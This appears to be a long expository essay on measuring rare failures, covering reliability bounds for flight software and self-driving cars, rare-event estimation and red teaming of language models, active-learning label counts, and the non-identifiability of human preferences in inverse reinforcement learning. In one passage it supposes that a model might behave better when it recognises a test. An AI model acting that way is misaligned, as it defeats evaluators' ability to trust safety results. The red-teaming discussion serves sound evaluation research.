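Engineers encountered this bound long before anyone applied it to language models. Designers of life-critical systems such as flight controls have traditionally aimed for a failure probability between 10^−7 and 10^−9 on a mission of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for this. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours fails on average once in 10^10 hours, so a tester with one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait is 114 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating this failure rate with 95% confidence takes three times as long.

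Butler and Finelli also considered plotting how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs and extending the line. For one program in their data, the line reached the required rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Faster testing helps if the system handles few inputs. If it handles one a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.3 years. But a flight controller handles ten or more inputs every second, so these tests would save no time. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise concluded that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest".

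Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, asked the same question about self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. That distance is 3 divided by the death rate. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would require about 96deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 400 years to cover that distance. According to GlobalSpec, the most any developer's cars had driven by then was about 1.3 million miles.

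By March 2026 the driverless taxi company Waymo had driven about 221 million miles without a human at the wheel, still short of 275 million. Its evidence is much stronger for less extreme events. It reports 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 50. In Atlanta, 5.4 million miles were enough for Waymo to show significant reductions in injuries and airbag deployments. Human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have about a 30% chance of having none. Treating the more common crashes as evidence about deaths means assuming that the software prevents both to a similar degree.

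For language models, the trials are usually prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the bound to published safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model answers all of them safely, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate on such prompts is below 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would get a perfect score 59% of the time. Test writers also tend to produce many variants of the same prompt, which makes the results less informative. If the prompts come in groups of 25 and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts provide as much information as roughly 150 independent ones.

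### Looking for failures instead of waiting for them

These figures apply to a tester who draws trials at random and learns only whether each one failed. Testers can use fewer trials if they have more access to the system or assume more about it.

Red teaming, in which testers actively try to make a model misbehave, can find a failure in an afternoon that random testing would take years to find. It shows that the failure is possible but not how often it will happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a search can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice, or miss common ones because testers looked in the wrong place. A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model and failed against a safe one. In Kaur's example, a search succeeds against unsafe models 90% of the time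 and safe ones 10% of the time, so finding nothing divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the search succeeds against safe models 85% of the time, finding nothing cuts the odds by only a third. To learn these rates, testers need comparison models already known to be safe or unsafe. They must also assume that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

*Importance sampling* recovers the frequency. The tester alters the model so that it fails often, samples from the altered version, and corrects for the alteration:

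estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ p(y)/q(y)

The sum runs over the failing outputs y among n samples from the altered model, where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the original and altered models produce y. Suppose the altered model fails one time in ten, and each failing output is 100,000 times more likely than under the original model. Then 100 samples contain about ten failures, each weighted by 0.00001, and the estimate is about 10 × 0.00001 / 100, or one in a million.

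Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models to show why the frequency of harmful answers matters. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once with its most likely words. With 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. They then estimated these frequencies by importance sampling, using models altered by shifting their internal activations towards harmful answers. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could measure failure rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. In 500 ordinary samples, such a failure would not appear at all 95% of the time.

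The method requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harmful answers. In this study, the judge was another language model. Each estimate also applies only to one exact wording of a request. For one request, Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully about once in a million tries, but a paraphrase raised the estimate to 19%.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by retraining the model's weights to make the failure more likely. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could check independently. In the tests that were easiest to check, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, including the computation spent on retraining. With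 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the 95th-percentile error for these events averaged a factor of about 16.

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate when a model can fail in several ways. Suppose one route to failure has a probability of one in ten million and another has nine in ten million, and the altered model almost always takes the first. The estimates will cluster near one in ten million, although the true total is one in a million. Yang and colleagues warn that a tester cannot tell from the samples whether the altered model covers routes that haven't yet appeared in them.

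Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause the model partway through its answers, without altering it, and give more of the sampling budget to the beginnings that seem most likely to end in failure. This is efficient only if the model's internal activity helps predict how an answer will end.

Jones and colleagues use the riskiest prompts in a test set to predict the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. They estimate each prompt's chance of producing the harmful output, take the ten highest, and fit a line that relates these chances to the number of prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 succeeds once in a million tries and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The number of zeros falls from six to four, and the method assumes it will keep shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts. The worst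 prompt in 100,000 would then succeed about once in 60 tries. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test set, which may not be true if attackers adapt to the model.

Testers can also try to calculate the failure rate from the model's internal workings. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with importance sampling over inputs in small models. Both beat random sampling, and importance sampling did better. But they adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, dropped the adjustment and found that importance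 sampling often produced no examples of the rarest outputs and so estimated their probability as zero.

Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. It draws thousands of possible internal states, keeps those closest to producing the unwanted output, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If each round keeps one state in ten and reaching the output takes six rounds, the estimated probability is one in a million. They tested the method on outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, in models with one to four layers, but not in the larger models that people use.

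The method draws internal states from a formula fitted to the model's real ones, so its estimates can be far too low when extreme states are more common than the formula predicts. An older method that also works on internal states tends to overestimate. It was less accurate overall but scored better when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, as a tester worried about catastrophes might.

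## Choosing which examples a person labels

In the Atari experiments, the watcher labelled every frame in the order it appeared, and almost all of them were harmless. In *active learning*, the learner chooses which examples a person labels. The learner starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples, picks one, asks for its label and uses the answer to pick the next. In *passive learning*, the person labels examples drawn at random. A rule's error rate is the share of new examples it gets wrong. Theorists usually count how many labels are needed to find a rule with an error rate of at most ε, and don't count the unlabelled examples.

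Active learning saves the most on threshold rules. Suppose a program scores messages from 0 to 1, and a moderator would remove every message above some cut-off that the learner doesn't know. The learner sorts 1,023 unlabelled messages by score and asks about the middle one. If the moderator would remove it, the cut-off must be lower, so the learner continues with the lower half. The cut-off has 1,024 possible positions among these messages, and ten labels are enough to find the right one. A passive learner would need all 1,023 labels to get the same information. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) gives the general rates for reaching an error rate of ε as about log₂(1/ε) labels for halving and on the order of 1/ε for random labelling. With ε = 0.001, that is 10 labels against roughly 1,000. Making ε ten times smaller adds three or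 four labels to halving but multiplies the number of random labels by ten.

The saving can disappear if the moderator removes only messages in a narrow band of scores. If the messages are divided into 500 equal groups by score and the band covers exactly one group, a filter that removes nothing is wrong on 0.2% of messages. A learner that must reach 0.1% error therefore has to find the band. It can only check the groups one at a time, which takes about 250 labels on average and up to 499 in the worst case. The number of labels grows in proportion to 1/ε, as it does with random labelling.

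Nearly all of this effort goes into finding the first message to remove. After that, the learner can find both ends of the band by halving, which takes about 22 labels for a total error of 0.001. If the band covers 5% of messages, a random search finds it after 20 labels on average, so the total is about 42. But the band's width isn't known in advance. If the first 20 labels include no message to remove, the band may be narrower or may not exist. By the rule of three, it takes about 3/p labels to rule out a band that covers a share p of the messages.

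### The star number

Hanneke and Yang found a number that separates classes of rules like thresholds from classes like bands. A set of examples is a *star set* if the class contains a base rule and, for each example in the set, another rule that disagrees with the base rule on that example and no other in the set. The *star number*, written s, is the size of the largest star set, or infinity if there is no largest.

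A star set requires many labels when the base rule is the right one. Each of the other rules remains possible until the learner checks the one example where it differs from the base rule, so the learner has to check every example.

Thresholds have a star number of 2, because the set can contain one example on each side of the cut-off. A third example would share a side with one of these, and moving the cut-off past the further of the two would also change the label of the nearer one. Bands have an infinite star number, since a narrow enough band can pick out any one of a million messages. So do rules that divide a plane with a straight line, because if the examples lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest. The same construction works in higher dimensions.

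When labels contain no errors, Hanneke and Yang prove that the number needed in the worst case lies between these two bounds, leaving out constant factors:

max{ min(s, 1/ε), d, log(min(1/ε, |C|)) } ≲ labels ≲ min{ s, d/ε, s·d/log s } × log(1/ε)

Here d is the VC dimension and |C| is the number of rules in the class. The number of labels the learner needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε if the star number is finite, but is at least on the order of 1/ε if the star number is infinite. For classes with infinitely many rules, no growth rate between these two is possible.

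Knowing more about the rule can therefore greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If the moderator's band is at least 0.1 wide on the scale from 0 to 1, the star number is between 20 and 22. With ε = 0.001, the lower bound is then about 20 labels and the upper bound about 100, again without constants, compared with a lower bound of about 1,000 for bands of any width. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) similarly restricts linear rules to *decision stumps*, which compare a single feature with a cut-off. With 20 features and the same ε, its method needs on the order of 200 labels, and its lower bound is roughly 30.

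### Asking for something other than a label

The star number applies to a learner that asks for one label at a time, while the counting bound by Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis applies to a learner that can ask any yes-or-no question. The *covering number* of a class is the smallest number of rules needed so that every rule in the class is close to at least one of them. Two rules are close if they disagree on few examples. The number of questions the learner needs is at least about the logarithm of the covering number.

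For bands, this bound is very low. Suppose the scores are spread evenly, and consider only the bands whose ends lie on a grid with steps of 0.002. There are about 125,000 of these, and any two disagree on at least 0.2% of messages. A learner with an error below 0.1% must therefore pick the right one, which takes at least 17 yes-or-no questions. Finding a narrow band by asking for labels takes hundreds of labels. Much of the difference comes from the kind of question, since with the region queries of *Active Learning with Simple Questions*, a learner can find the right group among 500 with nine questions.

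*Comparison queries* are another option for linear rules. The learner shows the person two examples and asks which is further towards the "remove" side. Suppose 1,000 messages are evenly spaced on a circle, and a straight line separates the one bad message from the others. Finding it with labels alone takes about 500 labels on average. But messages nearer the bad one on the circle are also further towards the "remove" side, so comparing two neighbours shows which direction leads to it. Each answer rules out half of the remaining positions, so about ten comparisons and one label are enough.

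*Active classification with comparison queries* (2017) proves a general version. When a person answers both label and comparison questions, the number of questions needed to label n examples can grow roughly like log n, given an assumption such as a wide enough gap between the examples and the boundary. Without such assumptions, the worst case again grows in proportion to n. The person must also be able to judge degree consistently, so a moderator who can say only "keep" or "remove" cannot answer the comparison questions.

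Wang and Dughmi examine a third possibility, letting the learner make up its own examples. For straight-line rules in a plane, this brings the number of labels back down to the order of log(1/ε), because the learner can ask about points far outside the pool, where it quickly finds one "keep" and one "remove". It then repeatedly halves the segment between them to find a point on the boundary, and two such points determine the line. For bands, made-up examples don't help, because a narrow band is just as hard to hit with an invented score as with a real one.

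People may also be unable to label invented examples. Wang and Dughmi note that such queries can be unnatural or hard to interpret, which has given the method a reputation for being impractical. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025), which studies linear rules on data that follow a bell curve in every direction, points out that even a tiny amount of noise could make the answers to far-out queries useless. Its own method tolerates noise, but it needs on the order of 1/p or 1/ε labels, whichever is smaller, where p is the share of examples with the rarer label, plus a number that grows with the number of features. Rare cases therefore still take many labels to find, even when the learner can ask about any example.

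### When labels contain errors

Real labels contain mistakes, and careful people disagree about some ambiguous cases. The *noise rate*, η, is the share of labels that the best rule in the class gets wrong. With noise, the learner's rule may have an error of at most η + ε, so ε is the error allowed beyond that of the best rule.

Plain halving is unreliable when labels are noisy. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, ten labels in a row are all correct only 35% of the time, and a single mistake permanently sends the search into the wrong half. The learner can instead get nine labels at each step and follow the majority. This takes 90 labels and finds the right cut-off about 99% of the time, provided the labels are independent. Asking one moderator nine times about the same message may therefore achieve nothing.

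Repetition works here because every label is much better than a coin toss. Hanneke and Yang prove that if each label is wrong with probability at most β, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2β)², ignoring logarithms, for classes with a finite star number. The factor is about 1.6 when β is 10% and 100 when β is 45%.

Noise increases the number of labels needed much more when it is concentrated in ambiguous cases. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning Through Abstention*, reduce the problem to a single very common example that people label "yes" with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. Finding out which is the same as deciding which way a slightly biased coin leans, and it takes on the order of 1/ε² labels. After 2,500 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads is typically off by about one percentage point, which is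 as large as the lean if ε is 0.01. Choosing examples well doesn't help, because there is only one example to label.

Matti Kääriäinen used this idea in 2006 to prove a bound for every class of rules. For any η greater than ε, there is a problem on which an active learner needs on the order of η²/ε² labels. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, strengthened it to:

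labels ≳ d·η²/ε²

The proof uses d examples on which the class can produce every pattern of labels. One of them is very common, and its label is always "yes". The other d − 1 are rare, and each has a random label, with either "yes" or "no" slightly more likely. To reach its target, the learner must identify the more likely label for at least three quarters of these rare examples, and a label on one gives no information about the others.

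With d = 100, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 10,000 labels. The corresponding bound for passive learning, dη/ε², gives 100,000. The active-learning bound is η times the passive one because active learning doesn't use labels on the common example, whose answer is obvious. Both bounds have ε² in the denominator, so reducing ε to 0.001 raises them to one million and ten million. For a threshold learned from error-free labels, the same reduction adds three or four labels.

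These figures leave out constants, which are large here. In the proof's example with these values, the 99 coins together make up 24% of the data, and each comes up "yes" either 58% or 42% of the time. With about 17 labels for a coin, a learner can tell which way it leans three times out of four, so an active learner needs roughly 1,700 labels. A passive learner needs about 7,000, because three quarters of its labels go to the common example. The constant in Beygelzimer and colleagues' proof is smaller still, so the proof guarantees only that the learner needs more than 114 labels. The formula is therefore more reliable for predicting how the number of labels changes with ε than for setting a labelling budget.

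For thresholds, the number of labels needed depends heavily on where the noise falls. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, Kääriäinen's bound is on the order of 10,000 labels for the worst arrangement of noise. If the same 10% error rate applies evenly to all messages, the 90 labels from the majority-vote search are enough.

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy show that even when every label is correct, a learner can again need on the order of 1/ε² labels if the true rule lies outside the class it is using. Letting the learner decline some cases can avoid this. If the penalty for declining is slightly lower than the expected penalty for guessing at random, the number of labels can again grow like log(1/ε) whenever it would with error-free labels and a true rule inside the class. This suits oversight well when a person can take over the declined cases, but the person's time on those cases must also be counted.

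### Keeping the choice from misleading the learner

Choosing which examples to label can also introduce bias. If a learner stops requesting labels for some kinds of message because its predictions seem certain, no labels will reveal its errors on them. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that some early methods could fail to find the best rule even with an unlimited number of labels.

Their remedy is to choose examples at random, but with unequal probabilities. When an example arrives, the learner compares the predictions of all the rules that are still plausible. The more these predictions differ, the higher the probability p that the learner asks for the label. Each label it receives counts 1/p times, which corrects for the unequal probabilities, as in importance sampling.

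In their experiments, one version used less than a third of the labels to tell handwritten 3s from 5s about as accurately as a learner that had them all. On five other standard data sets, a simpler version used between 40% and 82% of the labels. Its error rate was three percentage points lower than passive learning's on one data set and within one point on the other four. These savings are much smaller than those from halving on a noise-free threshold.

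### A saving for every class

The lower bound allows active learning to save a factor of η, but for a long time nobody knew whether a learner could always achieve this. Earlier guarantees contained an extra factor, often the *disagreement coefficient*. Suppose the learner has narrowed its choice to rules that differ from the best rule on at most 1% of examples. If the rules are thresholds, their cut-offs are close together and they disagree only about the 2% of examples around the best cut-off, which gives a coefficient of 2. If the rules are bands and the best rule is to remove nothing, the remaining bands can be anywhere, so they disagree about every example and the coefficient is 100. With η = 0.1, a coefficient of 10 is enough to cancel the whole saving.

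Hanneke and Yang had already proved that active learning always helps under a condition called *Tsybakov noise*, which limits how many examples can have labels that are close to a coin toss. When the limit is fairly loose, the star number hardly matters, and all classes with the same VC dimension need about the same number of labels. At one such setting (α = 0.4 in the usual notation), reducing ε tenfold multiplies the number of labels by about 16, ignoring logarithmic factors. For passive learning the factor is about 40, based on the rate that *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) proved to be the best possible.

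*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed the extra factor without any such condition on the noise. The leading term in the number of labels, which dominates when ε is small compared with η, is smaller than for the best possible passive learner by a factor proportional to η. This holds for every class with a finite VC dimension, including bands and general linear rules. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) settles how many labels on randomly drawn examples are needed at each noise rate, up to constants.

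The method separates ambiguous examples from clear ones. Suppose two rules have nearly the same error rate but disagree on many messages. Exactly one of them is right on each of those messages, so each rule is right about half the time there. Hanneke and colleagues use this to find the ambiguous messages and set them aside, and they describe Hanneke's active learner as using a similar strategy. On the remaining messages, the good rules mostly agree, and a few labels are enough to choose between them. The ambiguous messages need many labels, but two rules that are each wrong on 10% of messages can disagree on at most 20%, so the learner can concentrate its labels on a small part of the data.

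The remaining terms can still be larger than the leading term. Problems with a low noise rate include error-free ones, so a learner that has to handle all of them is still subject to the bound for error-free labels. For bands with a noise rate of 1% and ε = 0.001, the leading term is about 200 labels, but just finding a narrow band can require on the order of 1,000. Passive learning needs about 20,000, so active learning still saves a lot. As the noise rate falls towards zero, the number needed for passive learning falls to the order of 1/ε too, and for bands the advantage of active learning shrinks to a constant factor or a logarithm. Active learning therefore has a guaranteed advantage with noisy labels that it doesn't have with perfect ones.

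### Replacing 100,000 labels with 500

Some practical savings are much larger than a factor of η. Google Research's post *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (August 2025) describes a method for training language models on tasks such as finding unsafe advertisements. PulseAugur's *Google AI develops active learning to cut LLM training data by 10,000x*, a machine-written summary, reports that the experiments cut the training data from 100,000 examples to fewer than 500. That is more than a 200-fold reduction, but well short of the 10,000-fold reduction in the post's title. The summary also reports that the model's agreement with human experts rose by up to 65%.

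joejoe1313 (2025), a blogger who summarised the post under the same title, gives the steps. A language model first labels a large pool of examples from a prompt, with few or no examples to guide it. A clustering program then groups similar examples and looks for places where those labelled "safe" overlap with those labelled "unsafe". Experts label only these confusing cases. Google's researchers train the model on the new labels and repeat the process.

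They measure agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance agreement. If 95% of advertisements are harmless, two people who each call a random 95% of them harmless will agree on about 90% of them without reading any. Their kappa is zero, while perfect agreement gives one.

These results are consistent with the lower bounds, which apply to the hardest problem in a class and to a learner that starts with no information except the class of rules. The language model had already learned much about advertisements from its earlier training, so it began with a reasonable guess and the experts only had to correct it. Its first labels also pointed to likely unsafe examples, which removed much of the long search that narrow bands otherwise require.

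The 100,000 labels in the comparison were not a proven minimum either, and many may have added no new information. Better labels also reduce the number needed, because halving the noise rate η divides the bound dη²/ε² by four. Solving the same formula for ε gives the smallest extra error a learner can guarantee from n labels, which is about η√(d/n). With 500 labels, d = 100 and η = 0.1, that is about 4.5 percentage points, leaving out constants. A small set of labels can thus produce a useful classifier, even if it isn't within 0.1% of the best possible one.

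The method is weakest where the language model is confidently wrong. If it labels a whole type of unsafe advertisement as safe, those examples won't overlap with any it labels as unsafe, so the experts may never see them. If these advertisements are rare, a randomly chosen test set may not contain any either.

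## Inferring what a person wants from what they do

In the problems so far, a learner could eventually settle the question with enough labels, trials or answers. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. A person's goals, however, are not identifiable from their behaviour alone.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a way to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step, and searches for a policy that earns a high total. The inverse problem is to start with a person's policy and find the reward function behind it. The method can work at a large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of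 recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. One of them is the reward that is zero everywhere, because it makes every action equally good and so any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule selects one reward, but nothing in the behaviour shows that it is the right one.

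### Planners and rewards

Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally, but real people forget, procrastinate and misjudge. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, π = p(R). They suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so that a shortage of data can't explain any failure to infer R.

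Even then, every reward function remains possible. For any policy π and any reward R, some planner turns R into π, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π.

Suppose Tom smokes after dinner every evening and never smokes at work. The table gives four explanations.

| Tom's planner | Tom's reward | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks what he wants most | Likes smoking after dinner, dislikes it at work | Have cigarettes ready after dinner |
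| Anti-rational: picks what he wants least | Dislikes smoking after dinner, likes it at work | Hide the cigarettes after dinner and offer them at work |
| Indifferent: follows a fixed routine | Wants nothing | Anything |
| Weak-willed: gives in to cravings after dinner | Wants never to smoke | Hide the cigarettes after dinner |

All four explanations predict the same behaviour. If Tom throws a packet away, his friends may favour the last explanation, but the first can still fit if Tom also enjoys throwing cigarettes away.

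Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that a helper that has to act without knowing the reward can do very badly. Whatever it does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible. In the Heaven or Hell problem, for example, tossing a coin gives an expected regret of half the maximum.

### Simple explanations

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't rule out the idea that Tom always picks what he wants least, even though that idea seems contrived. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

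Any pair of planner and reward that fits a person's behaviour also generates it. Adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", therefore turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy. So no program for a pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.

A few instructions are also enough to turn a program for Tom's policy into any of the three pairs. The indifferent pair uses the whole program as the planner and sets the reward to zero. The rational pair has a reward of 1 for whatever Tom does in each situation and 0 for everything else, and a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward gives the anti-rational pair. All three pairs are therefore close to the shortest possible length. The signs of the true pair can be reversed in the same way, so Tom's true reward and its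 exact opposite belong to explanations of nearly equal length.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the shortest program for Tom's policy is a million bits long and each conversion adds at most 100 bits. Every pair that fits then has at least 999,900 bits, and the three artificial pairs have at most 1,000,100 each, so the true pair can be at most 200 bits shorter than any of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair is much longer, because it has to record how strong each of Tom's biases is. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as a bias, so a policy alone does not determine which biases to list. But their claim that the true pair is longer is a conjecture and may be wrong. The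 shortest program for a chess engine's policy may well be "search for moves that lead to a win", which already contains the natural planner and goal. The natural pair would then be about as short as the artificial ones. Even so, an observer could call the whole program a planner, including its goal of winning, and set the reward to zero. Finding the shortest program may therefore explain how the engine works but not which part of it to count as a preference.

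The proven part also has a weakness. Under the usual simplicity rule, each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, so a gap of 200 bits is enormous. But which pair the gap favors depends on the programming language, not on Tom's behavior. Someone could design a language that gives the true pair the shortest code, but they would already have to know the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what that means.

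Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Counting running time as well as length still leaves the indifferent pair near the minimum, because that pair takes no longer to run than the policy. A rule that the planner and the reward must be about equally complex excludes all three artificial pairs, but an observer can still satisfy it by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the rational pair in the rest.

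### What a model of the person adds

Most of the ambiguity disappears if the observer knows the planner. A common choice is the *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which a person usually takes the best action but sometimes makes mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better action. Suppose someone chooses tea 70% of the time, coffee 20% and water 10%. With β = 1, tea is worth ln(70/20) ≈ 1.25 more than coffee, and coffee is worth about 0.69 more than water. Someone who always chose tea would not reveal whether they prefer coffee or water, which matters when tea is unavailable.

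Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains unknown even with unlimited data. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by some combination of two changes. One is *potential shaping*:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

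Here s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount factor (how much a reward counts if it comes one step later) and Φ can assign any number to each situation. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 for a café and 0 everywhere else. Entering the café then adds 9 to the reward, and leaving one step later subtracts 10. That subtraction counts as 9 at the moment of entering, so the two changes cancel and no choice changes.

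The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action without altering the average. If a bus is late half the time, a reward of 10 for being on time and 0 for being late has the same average as the reverse, so a person's decision to take the bus can't show whether they prefer it to be on time or late.

Neither change matters if a system uses the learned reward in the same environment with the same discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that all the remaining reward functions then rank every policy in the same order. The ambiguity matters when either one changes. If the bus becomes punctual 90% of the time, taking it is worth 9 under one reward and 1 under the other. A helper that could cycle instead, for a reward of 4, would take the bus under the first reward and cycle under the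 second. If the discount factor falls to 0.5, the penalty for leaving the café counts as only 5, and a pointless visit earns 4.

Economists call this problem *dynamic discrete choice* and use extra facts to remove the ambiguity. With 100 situations and five actions in each, a reward function that depends on the situation and the action has 500 values. Behaviour supplies only 400 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. Rawat and Rust explain that the observer can work out the remaining rewards by knowing the reward of one action in each situation, the discount factor, and how the environment responds. In a study of serial fiction, for example, Lee and colleagues assumed that a reader who stops reading gets a reward of zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly but may wrongly predict what people will do when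 conditions change.

Watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments can also determine the reward up to a constant, but only if the observer knows the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers behaviour in every situation, so watching Tom in more environments would not show which of the four explanations is right.

### When the model is wrong

No simple planner describes people exactly. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who wrongly assumes a person is Boltzmann-rational still learns a reward with the right optimal policies if, in each situation, the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. That requirement is fairly weak. But for the learned reward to rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about β.

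*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, for the standard models, an observer's mistake about the discount factor or about how the environment responds can cause a large error in the inferred reward, however small the mistake. The café example shows why. If Φ is 10,000 for the café, the bonus for entering is 9,000 and the penalty for leaving is 10,000. When γ is 0.9, discounting reduces the penalty to 9,000, so the two cancel. When γ is 0.89, it reduces the penalty to 8,900, so every visit earns 100. With a larger Φ, an even smaller mistake about γ would do as much harm.

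Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. Someone who barely prefers the bus to cycling might take it 50.1% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference 49.9%. An observer would need roughly a million choices to tell them apart, as with the slightly biased coin in active learning. If the person also has a slight habit that the observer's model leaves out, even that many choices could point to the wrong preference.

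These are worst-case results, and real people may not have preferences like the ones in the café example. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such reward functions in advance might restore some guarantees, provided the true one isn't ruled out too. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the person led to large errors, but more accurate models reduced those errors.

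Most models also assume that the person's policy stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning. Someone new to a city may order several dishes they dislike before finding a good one, and an observer who treats the early orders as settled choices will infer the wrong preferences.

### Where the missing information could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards will let a system infer the rest from data. A single assumption can exclude a lot. For example, if people rarely burn their hands on purpose, a planner that always picks the worst option fits almost nobody. But that assumption doesn't show whether Tom is rational or weak-willed, and the results on wrong models show that a nearly true assumption may not be enough.

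People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. An AI system could adopt these assumptions instead of inventing its own. They help least where people disagree. In a study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People's accounts of their own values can also change with the order of the questions.

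When several explanations predict the same behaviour, evidence from inside the person could show which is right. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet in poker with a very strong hand. She may want to win money, or to flatter Bob by losing to him, because his confident play suggests that his hand is even better. If Alice were a program, her code could show whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. This works only if the observer knows what the variables in the code stand for, and nobody has equivalent knowledge of the human brain.

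An observer could also ask Tom whether he wants to quit smoking. But speaking is an action too, and a planner that makes Tom lie about smoking also fits everything he does and says. His answer helps only if the observer assumes that he usually tells the truth about what he wants. This assumption is much easier to accept than a complete model of his behaviour.

Large language models may make such assumptions easy to supply. They have learned from large amounts of text in which people explain what others want and where they go wrong, so a model can probably give a sensible account of Tom without any new human input. The model can learn from observation what people would say about Tom, but someone has to decide whether to treat those statements as the truth about what he wants. Someone also has to decide whose judgement counts when the people who wrote the text disagree, and make the system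 act on that judgement instead of just predicting it.

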